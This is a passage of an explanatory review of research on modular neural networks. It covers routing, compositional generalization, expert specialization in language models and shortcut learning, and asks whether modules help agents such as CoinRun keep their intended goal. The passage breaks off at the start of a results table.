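Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 networks. For each task, they averaged each design's results over five random seeds and counted the best design as the winner. The table gives the share of tasks each design won. The first three columns of figures are for data like the training data, and the last is for shifted data.

| Network and task type | Ideal routing best of four | Learned routing best of four | Learned routing beats monolithic | The same, shifted data |
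|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, classification | 76.0% | 5.6% | 89.6% | 83.2% |
| Feedforward, regression | 64.8% | 8.8% | 76.8% | 100% |
| Attention, classification | 61.2% | 10.0% | 69.6% | 76.4% |
| Attention, regression | 42.8% | 10.4% | 51.6% | 44.4% |
| Recurrent, classification | 64.8% | 3.2% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| Recurrent, regression | 77.6% | 0% | 13.6% | 5.6% |

Learned routing usually beat the monolithic network, but often by a small margin, and it did much worse on recurrent regression. It was the best of the four designs on at most about a tenth of tasks. Label-only routing was best more often, but its modules were only marginally more specialized, so irrelevant inputs are not the main reason routers fail to find the right division.

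With only a few rules, the monolithic network often did as well as the modular ones or better. With more rules, ideal routing gained a larger advantage, but learned routers collapsed more, specialized less, and fell further short of ideal routing.

For the shifted data, the researchers doubled the variance of the inputs and varied the sequence length, which was 10 in training. The table shows the hardest case, a length of 30. Ideal routing still won most often in every row except attention regression, where label-only routing won 42.4% of tasks and ideal routing 34.4%. Mittal and colleagues call these the simplest possible shifts and note that the results often tracked performance on familiar data. All the rules remain correct under such shifts, so no proxy diverges from the intended rule. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence about specialization but little about goals. The researchers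 also did not tune the training settings or test hard routing, so better routers may well be possible.

### Why the data must have the right structure

The theory of Jarvis and colleagues helps explain why modules fail to specialize. Each item in their data has features and a unique identity code. A deep linear network learns such data in modes, each of which links a pattern across the inputs to a pattern across the outputs. Because an item's features and identity code always appear together, the mode that carries the general rule in a dense network also carries identity codes.

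Isolating a general rule is useful because the rule takes fewer examples to learn than the full problem. With three binary features there are eight possible items. The full problem has rank 8, meaning it varies in eight independent directions, because each item's identity code is independent of the others. The network therefore has to see all eight items to learn it. The features alone have rank 3, so three items are enough to learn them unless two are exact opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. Of the 56 ways to choose three items, 32 (57%) avoid this. Of the 70 ways to choose four, 64 (91%) are sufficient. A module that deals only with features would therefore very probably generalize to all eight items after seeing four, and the advantage grows with the number of features.

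Jarvis and colleagues define systematic generalization as finding and learning a lower-rank part of this kind, so modules can help only if the dataset contains one. The division into modules must also match that part exactly. Grouping any of the identity outputs with the feature outputs made the network behave like a dense one.

They also tested the idea on images of three handwritten digits placed side by side. The network had to label each digit separately, using 30 output units, and the whole number, using 1,000. One version was a single convolutional network, and the other had two streams with half as many filters each, one for the digit labels and one for the whole-number labels. Only the split network's digit labels generalized well to new images. Both streams received the entire image, so dividing the outputs was enough here, probably because an image has no separate identity code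 that a stream could exploit. But to divide the outputs, the researchers had to know which labels belonged together.

The same difficulty appears in neural module networks, more elaborate systems that assemble a network for each input from modules meant for particular subtasks. Jarvis and colleagues cite work by Bahdanau and colleagues (2019) in which the modules became coupled to one another and did not learn useful separate jobs without strong regularizers (extra training terms) tailored to the task.

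### What undivided networks separate and what they duplicate

Older work looked for modules in networks that nobody had divided into parts. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, trained a network on a whole task and froze its weights. Then, on a single part of the task, they trained a mask, which is a set of on/off switches, one for each weight. A penalty pushed each switch towards "off" unless the network needed that weight. The weights left on form the module for that part of the task. Inverting the mask removes those weights and shows whether the rest of the network still works without them.

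The researchers tested whether networks use different weights for different functions and reuse the same weights when they perform the same function twice. Ordinary networks tended to do the first but not the second.

In a test of separation, networks learned to add or multiply two-digit numbers, with one input indicating the operation. Addition and multiplication shared many weights near the input and output but fewer in the hidden layers. When a feedforward network kept only the weights for one operation, it tended to perform that operation whatever the input indicated. A recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers instead, which suggests its two operations were more entangled.

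To test whether networks reuse weights for the same operation, the researchers trained them to compute a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks learned two adders, although one would have been enough. When the researchers deleted the weights for a + b from a recurrent network, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 2%, while its accuracy on c + d stayed at 100%. Whether two functions shared weights depended more on whether they used the same inputs and outputs than on how similar the functions were. In another task, the researchers could push a network towards reuse, but only because they knew which weights it should reuse. They note that designers seldom know this.

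If a network builds a separate copy of a goal for each set of inputs, each copy learns only from its own task. This undermines the hope, drawn from the neural race theory of Saxe and colleagues, that networks will learn a goal faster if many tasks share it. Duplication would also make a wrong goal harder to remove, because deleting one copy would leave the others working.

Csordás and colleagues found something similar in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They trained the networks on the full range of commands and then fitted a mask to a restricted set, in which "jump" appeared only by itself. Although that set contained enough information to infer all the rules, fitting the mask removed almost half of the output-layer weights for the jump action, and the remaining network did poorly on the other commands. The original network evidently had weights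 specific to particular combinations of words instead of relying on general rules.

In image classifiers, the team found weights that mattered for only one class. Without the weights for "airplane", a network tended to classify airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background. A network can therefore have highly specialized parts and still depend on a shortcut such as background color.

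### Modules in language models that nobody imposed

Csordás and colleagues studied networks that were small by current standards. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for specialization in six models that are not mixtures of experts and have 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains that depend on different networks in the human brain: 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning.

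Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". For every neuron in the models' feedforward layers, the researchers calculated

score = (activity on original − activity on alternative) × gradient

where the gradient measures how strongly the neuron's activity affects the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores highly if it responds to the difference between the prompts and also influences the answer. This method, called attribution patching, approximates the effect of intervening on each neuron without having to do so one at a time.

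The researchers then compared the top 0.1% of neurons for each pair of tasks. The overlap, which is the number of neurons two tasks share divided by the number that belong to either, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. To test cause and effect, they replaced the activity of one task's top neurons with the activity the alternative prompt would have produced, and measured accuracy on another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points if the tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 if they were not. The effect was weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant.

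When the researchers grouped the tasks by neuron overlap, the groups matched the four domains much better than when they grouped them by prompt similarity. This suggests that the pattern isn't due only to tasks in the same domain using similar words.

Han and colleagues also tested GPT-2, a much older model with 124 million parameters. It answered both prompts in a pair correctly 77% of the time on the language tasks, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the reasoning domains. Its neurons showed the division between language and everything else, but not the finer division between kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues conclude that the modular pattern depends on a model being able to do the tasks. The comparison does show that the prompts and the method do not produce the pattern automatically. However, GPT-2 is at least 190 times smaller than the other models, and it usually favoured the same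 answer for both prompts, which leaves the method little to detect.

So specialization does not have to be enforced, but it is a matter of degree and does not give engineers a part they can cleanly remove. With the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap within domains was only 1.4 times that between domains. In Qwen2.5-32B, one of the six models, the same intervention on that larger set lowered accuracy by 43 points within a domain and by nearly 17 points in others. Setting the top 0.1% of neurons to zero, which is closer to deleting them, lowered accuracy within a domain by only 1.5 to 8.5 points, so most of the ability survived. The domains are also kinds of skill and knowledge, and the study does not show that a model's goals are stored in a separate set of neurons.

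### What the experts in language models do

Mixtures of experts enforce a division with a router, which sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of the experts in a layer. Some researchers, including Muennighoff and colleagues (2025), have reported that experts specialize in broad subjects such as biology or coding, but others have reported that they specialize in simple properties of tokens and syntax.

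In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts mostly perform narrow tasks. They tested how well a simple classifier could detect each of 58 concepts from a single neuron. The classifier often succeeded almost perfectly with neurons in experts, but struggled with neurons in models without experts. Neurons matched single concepts most cleanly in models that activate the smallest share of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of them for each token. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because the classifier saw only tokens that the router had already sent to the expert, and the researchers used the best expert for each concept.

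They then had a language model describe what each of several hundred experts does, based on the passages where the expert's output was largest. They used a second prompt to test whether each description could help identify which new passages activated the expert, and most descriptions did well. One expert closes brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. Others continue patent documents or complete the names of Iranian administrative districts.

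To test whether these descriptions reflect what the experts contribute, Herbst and colleagues wrote new sentences to match the descriptions of 30 experts in the OLMoE model. On its own sentences, each expert was usually among the eight largest contributors to the predicted word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. The 80% figure means little by itself, because OLMoE uses only 8 of its 64 experts per token and would leave out a randomly chosen one 87.5% of the time. The evidence for the descriptions is how much more often the router chose an expert on matching sentences than on the others. The test measured experts' contributions to the output without removing any experts, so it does not show whether others could take over.

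They also give a weaker argument that experts specialize in narrow tasks rather than broad subjects. They sorted the vocabulary into groups and measured how far each expert's output departed from the average for its layer. In the late layers, the departure was much larger with 5,000 groups than with 10. But finer groups tend to raise this measure for any expert, so the examples and the matched sentences are better evidence.

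Specialization varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compared how strongly routers weighted each expert on Hebrew and on English text. In a Nemotron base model, routers weighted 18 of 128 experts more heavily on Hebrew and 16 more heavily on English, with no clear difference for the other 94 (73.4%). In a second base model, 56.2% of experts were weighted more heavily on one language. These figures average each expert's score over all layers, but experts with the same index in different layers are separate subnetworks, so the averages may hide some specialization.

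### Which forms of enforcement work

Designers can count on modules to specialize when they assign the jobs themselves, but this takes information that ordinary training does not require. Ideal routing needs a correct label on every example to show which module should handle it. Gradient routing also needs labels, to decide which examples may update which part. Restricting what a module receives and outputs, as Jarvis and colleagues did, requires knowing which inputs and outputs belong together. In a 2026 model cited by Han and colleagues, AlKhamissi and colleagues induced the experts to specialize in a way modelled on the brain. The model kept its reasoning performance and became easier to interpret and steer.

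Separate wiring, learned routers and load balancing need no such labels, but none guarantees that the modules will do distinct jobs. Very sparse routing in large language models seems to produce narrowly specialized modules without labels, but the designer can't choose what they specialize in and has to find out afterwards. Some researchers have looked for learning rules that align modules with the structure of a task. Such rules might reduce the need for labels.

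Labels are especially hard to supply for goals. In the original CoinRun levels, the agent has to jump at some moments and run at others, so a router can use the differences between those moments to send jumping and running to different modules. But no observation in those levels distinguishes seeking the coin from heading right. Without labels, a modular agent is therefore more likely to divide its skills than to separate the intended goal from the proxy.

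## Do modular networks generalize better to new combinations?

The best evidence for modularity comes from tasks whose parts the designer already knows. A network with modules that match those parts can learn from far fewer examples. It can also handle combinations of familiar elements that were absent from its training data, which researchers call compositional generalization. This ability could matter for how goals generalize, because many unfamiliar situations are new arrangements of familiar things.

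### Why matching parts need fewer examples

Suppose a function has nine inputs, and it takes 10 examples to cover the range of one input. A network with no built-in assumptions about the function needs examples of every combination of inputs, or 10⁹ in total. But if the function is a sum of nine functions, one for each input, there are only 9 × 10 = 90 values to learn. A network with one module per input can represent only sums of this kind, so it might need little more than 90 examples.

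Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, proved a version of this. They treat a network's output as a linear function of its weights, a common simplification. In their model, a monolithic network needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with m, the number of independent dimensions in the input. They then consider tasks with k parts:

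y(x) = (1/√k) Σ_j y_j(U_jᵀ x)

Here U_j is a projection that reduces the input x to b numbers before part j receives it. If the network has the same form and b stays small, the number of examples needed to reach a given error no longer depends on m, provided there are more training outputs than weights. In this theory, the benefit comes from the narrow input to each module, so modules that each received the whole input would gain nothing. This fits the finding by Jarvis and colleagues that splitting a network helps fully only when each module loses access to the misleading inputs.

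The theorem leaves open how the modules find the right projections, and ordinary training is bad at this. On a task built from sums of random sine waves, the monolithic network needed fewer examples than a modular one trained in the usual way. Boopathy and colleagues therefore added a step before training, which searches for projections that make the data easy to fit. A wrong projection scrambles the pattern, so the modules need large weights to reproduce it. The rule adjusts the projections to minimize

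Σ_i ‖θ_i‖² = yᵀ K⁻¹ y

where θ_i are the weights of module i, y holds the training outputs, and K records how similar each pair of examples looks after projection. The search runs once per module, from different random starting points, and then the whole network trains normally. With this rule, the modular network needed the fewest examples of the three, and its projections lined up closely with the true ones.

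The table gives results for two other tasks. The first is a nonlinear version of the sine-wave task. In the second, a network sees six small photographs joined together and has to sort each into one of ten classes, so guessing would score 10%. For the last row, the test used only combinations of six classes that never appeared in training.

| | Monolithic | Modular, ordinary training | Modular, with the rule |
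|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear sine waves, test error | 1.30 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Six photographs, accuracy | 42.9% | 45.7% | 50.5% |
| Six photographs, new class combinations | 42.6% | 45.3% | 49.9% |

The modular network with the rule leads by about seven percentage points on new combinations and by a similar margin on the ordinary test. Every network loses less than one point when the combinations are new. On this task, modules mainly helped the network recognize the photographs from limited data. Some of the lead may also come from weight sharing, because the modules all used the same classifier weights and the monolithic network had no equivalent.

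### Training on two quadrants

A purer test of new combinations comes from Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. Their networks had to learn a smooth hill centred on zero:

f(x₁, x₂) = exp(−2(x₁² + x₂²))

The training points lay in the two quadrants of a disc where x₁ and x₂ have the same sign, and the test points lay in the other two. Every network was therefore trained on the full range of each input, but never on a positive value of one with a negative value of the other.

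The modular network had a separate channel for each input, and the channels joined in a later layer. A second network had the same bottlenecked shape, but its first hidden layer received both inputs. A third was fully connected. In the new quadrants, the modular network did about as well as in the old ones, while the other two did much worse. Its channels had learned to square their inputs, up to a constant and a scaling factor. The modular network also generalized better than the others when the researchers replaced the hill with random combinations of sine waves and the quadrants with random patches. Since the bottlenecked network failed, the modular network's advantage came from keeping the inputs separate.

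But in two or three of 20 runs, the modular network learned a wrong function that fitted the training data as well as the correct one. In a simplified version of that function, each channel squares its input but keeps the sign, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and −0.5 becomes −0.25. When the inputs have the same sign, the channels' outputs add up to plus or minus (x₁² + x₂²), and the later layers only have to ignore the sign to get every training point right. At (0.5, −0.5), the channels cancel and the network outputs 1 instead of about 0.37. Qian and colleagues left the five highest and five lowest losses out of their averages, so the averages don't reflect these failures. Separate channels ruled out most of the wrong functions, but which of the remaining functions the network learned depended on its random starting weights.

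The study also tested two ways for a network to find such channels by itself. The first added noise to each neuron in proportion to its activity. If a network mixes two inputs and separates them again later, noise from one leaks into the other, so training under this noise favours separate channels. The second replaced the noise with a penalty on the product of each neuron's squared activity and its squared outgoing weights, which had the same effect. With either method, the network discovered the modules of a task with four independent functions, but the number of examples it needed grew exponentially with the number of inputs. The large savings in data therefore depend on a designer knowing the parts in advance.

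### When the layout does not match the task

*Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) showed that knowing the parts is not enough for a network to generalize if the connections between them are wrong. It tested networks on questions about images of scattered letters and digits, such as whether an A is to the left of a B. With 36 objects and four relations, there are 5,040 possible questions. In the hardest version, each object named first in a question appeared with only one second object in training, so the networks trained on 144 questions and had to answer the other 4,896.

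The modular networks had three modules, one for each of the two object words and one for the relation. In a tree layout, the object modules examined the image independently and passed their results to the relation module. In a chain layout, the first object module passed its result to the second, which passed its own to the relation module. The tree answered the new questions almost perfectly, while the chain did barely better than guessing, although it learned the questions easily when training covered all of them. Two general-purpose networks, MAC and FiLM, did better than the chain on the hardest version, with average error rates of 13.7% and 34.7% respectively.

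Bahdanau and colleagues then trained networks that learned whether to use the tree or the chain. On the hardest version, networks that started with a 10% probability of using the tree stayed with the chain and ended with error rates of 32% or 48%, depending on module type. Those that started at 50% ended with error rates below 2%. The chain can also fit the training questions, so training on them did little to shift the network away from it.

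Another experiment fixed the tree but let training determine which words each module read. The average error was 27% when each first object had one partner in training, but only 3% when it had two. Nine of the ten runs with two partners were nearly perfect. Slightly more varied training questions produced most of the improvement that hand-built assignments had produced.

How finely the network is divided also matters. D'Amario, Sasaki and Boix (2021), in *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?*, compared two designs for the network's middle stage, one with a single shared module and one with a separate module for each subtask. Both generalized almost perfectly on the original images, which contain five objects. With only two objects per image, the training data were more biased, and the design with separate modules did significantly better.

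### What the training data must contain

Even a network with the right structure needs training data that determine what each part does. Schug and colleagues (2024) studied a setting in which every task adds together a few modules from a fixed set. They identified two requirements for guaranteed generalization to new combinations: every module must appear in training, and the training tasks must not divide the modules into groups that are never combined with each other. Training only on A with B and on C with D, for example, violates the second requirement, and adding a task that combines B with C fixes this. Without that task, the two groups can develop different internal codes, which may be incompatible when A is first combined with C. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) extended the second requirement to networks of any architecture. If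 training never combines modules from different groups, different sets of modules can produce exactly the same training data.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (Li, 2025) gives a more general condition for compositional generalization, with a computer-checked proof. The network's components must connect in the same way as the task's components, and each component's output must distinguish everything the task requires it to distinguish and nothing more.

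Li's example illustrates the last requirement. The task is to compute (x₁ XOR x₂) XOR x₃, where XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The network trains on six of the eight possible inputs, all except 100 and 110. Suppose it has the right structure, with one component for the first XOR and one for the second. If the first component gives the same output for 10 as for 01, as it should, the second component handles 100 exactly as it handles 010, which was in training. But the network could also fit the training data if the first component gave 10 a value of its own. The second component would then never have received that value together with x₃ = 0, so its output for 100 could be anything.

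The wrong function from the two-quadrant task has the same fault. Its channels give different outputs for 0.5 and −0.5, although the hill treats them identically. Li suggests penalizing this kind of redundancy during training, so that architecture, data and penalties each enforce one of the requirements.

The theorem also defines the problem so that every input a component should receive in the test has already appeared in training, even though the whole input is new. This premise will matter for goals, and Li argues that no guarantee is possible without it or something equivalent.

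### Composition without imposed modules

Large monolithic networks can also generalize to new combinations. Redhardt and colleagues trained ordinary fully connected networks on tasks that each combined a few modules, and in some experiments held out more than 99% of the tasks for testing. The networks did better on the held-out tasks as the researchers made them larger and added training tasks. When tasks combined up to three of 16 modules, the larger networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on new combinations, where 1 is perfect, for all six ways the researchers described the task.

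They explain that as the number of tasks grows, composing modules takes far fewer neurons than memorizing each task. With M modules and K of them in each task, the number of tasks grows roughly as M^K, but the researchers proved that a fully connected network can handle all of them with a number of neurons proportional to M. The experiments suggest that training often finds such a compact solution, though less reliably when some modules are rare in the training data. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, generalized from fewer tasks than fully connected networks did.

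Making a network larger may not be enough to improve composition. *COGITAO* (2025), a benchmark of visual reasoning puzzles, tested two transformer designs and found no noticeable gain in composition between 1 million and 25 million parameters. But it used 100,000 training examples throughout, and Redhardt and colleagues found that larger networks help when there is enough data. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) found that training on more combinations of concepts improved generalization, but adding more images alone did not.

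Monolithic networks can also learn a rule and then apply it too weakly to new combinations. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, explain this with kernel models, which resemble networks whose hidden layers stay fixed while the output weights train. With two inputs, the output of such a model on a training example has three terms:

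f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + f₁₂(z₁, z₂)

The last term, f₁₂, is specific to each pair, so it contributes nothing to a pair that training never included. Training spreads the answer over every available term, so the part stored in f₁₂ is lost on new pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld derive the size of this "memorization leak" for addition of numbers from −4 to 4. If the pair term accounts for a fifth of the representation and training includes only pairs that contain a 0, the model gives 4.7 for 3 + 4. If training includes every pair that contains a number from −2 to 2, the model gives 6.4. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers showed the same shrinkage on image versions of the task.

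A network with a separate channel for each number and no pair term would avoid the leak completely, but it could learn only tasks in which each input contributes independently.

On present evidence, modularity is an efficient way to generalize to new combinations, but not the only way. Its advantage is greatest when the designer knows the parts and training covers few of their combinations, as in the hardest version of the letter task.

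### The argument from evolution

Modules are exponentially hard to discover, but Qian and colleagues suggest that evolution discovered the brain's modules over a very long time and that individuals inherit them. Two well-known simulations show selection pressures that could produce modules. Kashtan and Alon (2005) evolved small logic circuits, which were usually not modular under a fixed goal but became modular when the goal kept switching between problems with shared parts. For example, the goal switched between (x XOR y) AND (z XOR w) and (x XOR y) OR (z XOR w). A circuit with a separate module for each XOR could switch goals by changing only the part that combines them. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found that modules also evolve under a fixed goal if selection penalizes connections, and that the resulting networks adapt faster to new goals.

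Alignment researchers have taken up this work, partly because modular networks might be easier to understand. John Wentworth discussed Kashtan and Alon's results in the essay *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), and a later project looked for "selection theorems" that would predict when training produces modules.

An agent that adapts quickly to related goals will not necessarily keep its intended goal in a new situation. The circuits adapted after selection had begun to reward the new goal, whereas an agent that misgeneralizes gets no such correction before it acts. Also, if changing one gate turns the right goal into a related one, then the wrong goal is equally close, and a small accident of training could select it.

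An agent that could quickly learn to seek the coin meets one of the conditions in Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, because it is capable of pursuing the intended goal. Its modules might make the problem easier to fix once someone notices it.

Switching goals during training could help more directly. If training sometimes rewarded the CoinRun agent for reaching the coin and sometimes for reaching the wall, and told it which, the agent would have to learn to tell the two goals apart. But that would change the training data, and it could help a monolithic agent too.

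### New combinations and features that never came apart

Some goals are new combinations of familiar features. Suppose an agent learns to follow instructions by fetching red balls and blue keys, and someone then asks it for a red key. Suppose also that the training rooms contained distractors: a blue ball and a red box when the instruction was "red ball", and a green key and a blue box when it was "blue key". To earn its reward, the agent had to use both colour and shape. An agent with one module for colour and one for shape has learned "red" and "key" separately, and only needs to apply both to the same object. A monolithic agent might have learned "red ball" as a single unit, so modularity could make the agent more likely to pursue the intended goal in this case.

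If the distractors are removed, every training room contains one red ball and one blue key. The agent can then follow either instruction using colour alone or shape alone. Even with perfect colour and shape modules, it can learn to use only colour. If it later enters a room with a red ball and a red key, it has no reason to choose the key over the ball. The modules are the same as before, but the agent could earn the training reward without using both.

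CoinRun resembles the rooms without distractors. A coin in the middle of a level could count as a new combination, since the agent has seen coins and mid-level platforms before. A modular agent might perceive the scene correctly, with one module encoding the coin's position and another encoding the wall's. But the part of the agent that chooses where to go has never received different positions from the two modules. This violates the premise of Li's theorem, and the agent's choice depends on inductive bias.

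The same distinction limits what the experiments on composed goals can show. Redhardt and colleagues reproduced their main findings in a grid world where each task combined several reward functions, which is close to testing composition of goals. But the network received a full description of each task, so the experiment did not test whether it could infer from an ambiguous reward which goal the designers meant.

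Reinforcement learning can sometimes separate skills that always appear together in a model's training examples. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* that a language model trained on worked solutions may not learn such skills separately. Reinforcement learning lets the model try variations, and in experiments with sequences of text transformations, it allowed models to reuse individual skills in new sequences. When the researchers left a skill out of reinforcement learning, practice on that skill alone did not make up for the omission, but practice on sequences that used it did.

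This works only if the reward favours the variation that separates the skills. Let p be the share of attempts that contain the variation, and let Δ be how much more often those attempts succeed than the others. Among successful attempts, the share with the variation exceeds p by

p(1 − p)Δ / P(success)

If 20% of attempts contain the variation, and those attempts succeed 90% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time, the variation appears in 31% of the successes. If both kinds succeed equally often, it appears in 20%. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that aims for the coin and one that aims for the wall can succeed equally often, so Δ is zero and the reward doesn't favor either one.

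Some tasks fall between the red key and CoinRun. Their features vary separately in training, but some combinations appear more often than others. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied a task that resembles following an instruction, in which a cue specifies which of two features, such as colour or shape, determines whether an item goes left or right. There are six colours and six shapes, and half of each belong on the left. In the hardest version, training leaves out all nine combinations of a "right" colour with a "left" shape. Of the 27 combinations that remain, 18 go left when colour decides, and 18 go right when shape decides. A network can therefore be correct two thirds of the time by ignoring the item and choosing left whenever the cue is colour and right whenever it is shape. This shortcut is always wrong on the missing combinations.

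The kernel models either learned the correct rule or relied on the shortcut and memorized the exceptions. The outcome depended on details such as depth and the type of nonlinearity, even though the models' inputs represented the cue, colour and shape separately. Convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers all scored below chance on image versions of the hardest task. They scored above chance when training included more combinations and the cue became less predictive.

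A modular design that matches the task would rule out the shortcut, as a short calculation that is not in the paper shows. Give one module the cue and the colour, give another the cue and the shape, and add their outputs, with +1 for left and −1 for right. When colour decides, let g be the output of the colour module and h that of the shape module. A perfect fit to the training items requires

g(left) + h(left) = 1

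g(left) + h(right) = 1

g(right) + h(right) = −1

The first two equations give h(left) = h(right), so the missing combination, g(right) + h(left), must equal −1, which is correct. The same argument works when shape determines the answer. The monolithic networks could memorize the exceptions to their shortcut, but this network cannot, because no part of it receives both colour and shape.

The calculation works because training includes three of the four pairings of left and right features. But for a CoinRun agent with one module for the coin and one for the wall, the original levels give only one equation, g(coin) + h(wall) = 1, and any split of the credit between the modules satisfies it.

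## Can separate components keep intended features apart from shortcuts?

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that shortcuts usually extend through much of an ordinary network, rather than being stored in one place that engineers could enclose in a module and then retrain or delete. To isolate a shortcut, designers have to change how the network trains, and most ways of doing so also bring in extra data or labels.

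### Where shortcuts sit in ordinary networks

*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2025) compared classifiers trained on clean pictures with classifiers trained on pictures containing a misleading clue. The clue was a handwritten digit blended into the corner of each photograph in one dataset, the background behind a bird in another, and the person's gender in a third, where the task was to recognize blond hair. In the most skewed versions, the clue matched the label in at least 127 of every 128 images. The researchers then tested the networks on images where the clue had no predictive value. Training with the corner digit raised the error rate of ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, from 4.3% to 25.3%.

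Comparing the layers of two finished networks would not show where those 21 points came from, because the layers of a network adapt to one another during training. The researchers therefore divided each network into six blocks and trained hybrids. A clean network and a hybrid start with the same weights. At each step the clean network learns from a batch of clean images, and the hybrid learns from the skewed version of the same batch. The researchers then copy chosen blocks from the clean network into the hybrid, so the hybrid's other blocks learn from skewed images while adjusting to clean neighbours. They also built the reverse kind, with chosen blocks from a skewed network. Two differences in error then measure what the chosen blocks contribute:

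encoding = error(all blocks skewed) − error(chosen blocks clean, rest skewed)

forgetting = error(chosen blocks skewed, rest clean) − error(all blocks clean)

Encoding measures how far the chosen blocks lead the rest of the network towards the clue. Forgetting measures how much useful information they lose.

No single block accounted for the whole shortcut. In the ResNet-18 experiment, making only the fifth block clean removed 66% of the extra errors, and making only the fourth clean removed 46%. The reductions for the six blocks add up to 144%, so they cannot be shares of a total. Making one block skewed, with the other five clean, produced at most 5% of the extra errors.

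Groups of consecutive blocks showed a clearer order. Early and middle blocks mostly encoded the clue, and later ones lost the useful features. The final layer alone accounted for 67% to 88% of the forgetting across the three datasets and four architectures. In ResNet-18, a final layer trained on clean images cut the error from 25.3% to about 9%, even though every earlier block had learned from skewed images. The earlier blocks evidently still carried much of what the network needed. This may be partly because the networks started with weights trained on a large general image collection. The repair also required clean images, which an engineer facing an unknown shortcut doesn't have.

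The shortcuts' location also varied. A small transformer encoded the corner digit mostly in its second and third blocks, while all four architectures encoded gender mostly in the fifth, so a boundary that isolated one shortcut would not isolate the other.

### Subnetworks inside the layers

A shortcut that extends through every layer could still have its own weights within each layer. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) assume this in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*. Their theory divides the neurons into one group for the intended feature and another for the shortcut, and the groups have little lasting influence on each other. Under this assumption, training on all examples at once mainly strengthens the shortcut group, while training on small random batches mainly strengthens the intended-feature group. In their experiments with coloured digits, smaller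 batches reduced reliance on colour. This supports the prediction about batches, but a network without separate groups might respond the same way.

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) looked for such a subnetwork in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* They trained a network on digits whose colours usually matched their labels, so it learned to rely on colour. They then fitted a mask to the frozen weights, as Csordás and colleagues had done, and found a subnetwork that recognized the digits without relying on colour.

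Finding the subnetwork required labelled images in which colour and digit were unrelated. Choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so some of the subnetwork's skill may come from those images and not from the original network. Anyone who has such images could also retrain the network on them. Still, the result suggests that a network that relies on a shortcut may need less repair than its behaviour implies, which fits what Tsoy and Konstantinov found in the final layer.

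Disentangled representations might keep the features apart from the start, but correlated training data make this harder. Locatello and colleagues had proved their impossibility theorem for independent factors, but Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, trained 4,260 models on images in which some factors were correlated. A learned variable that should have followed one factor also responded to the factor correlated with it. The researchers could correct this with weak supervision during training or a small number of labels afterwards.

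A calculation that is not from their paper shows one reason for the mixing. Many disentanglement methods push the learned variables towards independence. If two normally distributed factors each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are independent, with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. The factors themselves are correlated, so this pressure favours the sum and difference over the true factors. If ρ = 0.9, the sum has 19 times the variance of the difference, and a model with limited capacity may drop the difference. If ρ = 1, as for the coin and the wall in the original CoinRun levels, the difference never varies, so the model can learn nothing about it.

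### Mixtures of experts under domain shift

Researchers have tested mixtures of experts on realistic changes in data more than any other modular design. In these tests, they train a network on several domains, which are sources or styles of images such as photographs or sketches, and then test it on a domain it has never seen.

An early paper in this line, Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Are Domain Generalizable Learners*, starts from a theory of how well an architecture suits a rule. If the rule breaks down into n parts, one for each module, the theory assigns the pair a value:

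alignment = n × (examples needed to learn the hardest part)

With four modules and a hardest part that takes 200 examples, the value is 800, and lower is better. Suppose one rule holds in both training and test domains, while a spurious rule holds only in training. Under the theorem, the network generalizes if the true rule's value is no larger than the number of training examples, and fails if the spurious rule's value is no larger than that number. A modular design can therefore help or harm depending on which rule it suits, as separate paths did in the two-feature example. The theorem covers only cases in which the network can learn just one of the two rules to the required precision, whereas in CoinRun a network can easily learn either.

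Li and colleagues then took a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, and replaced the feedforward part of two layers with a set of experts. A router chose experts for each patch. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) put six experts after the transformer and added several training penalties in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, the most recent work on the same benchmarks. The table gives accuracy on unseen domains for networks built on transformers of the same size.

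| Benchmark | Undivided transformer | 2022 experts, original figures | 2022 experts, figures in the 2026 paper | 2026 experts with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
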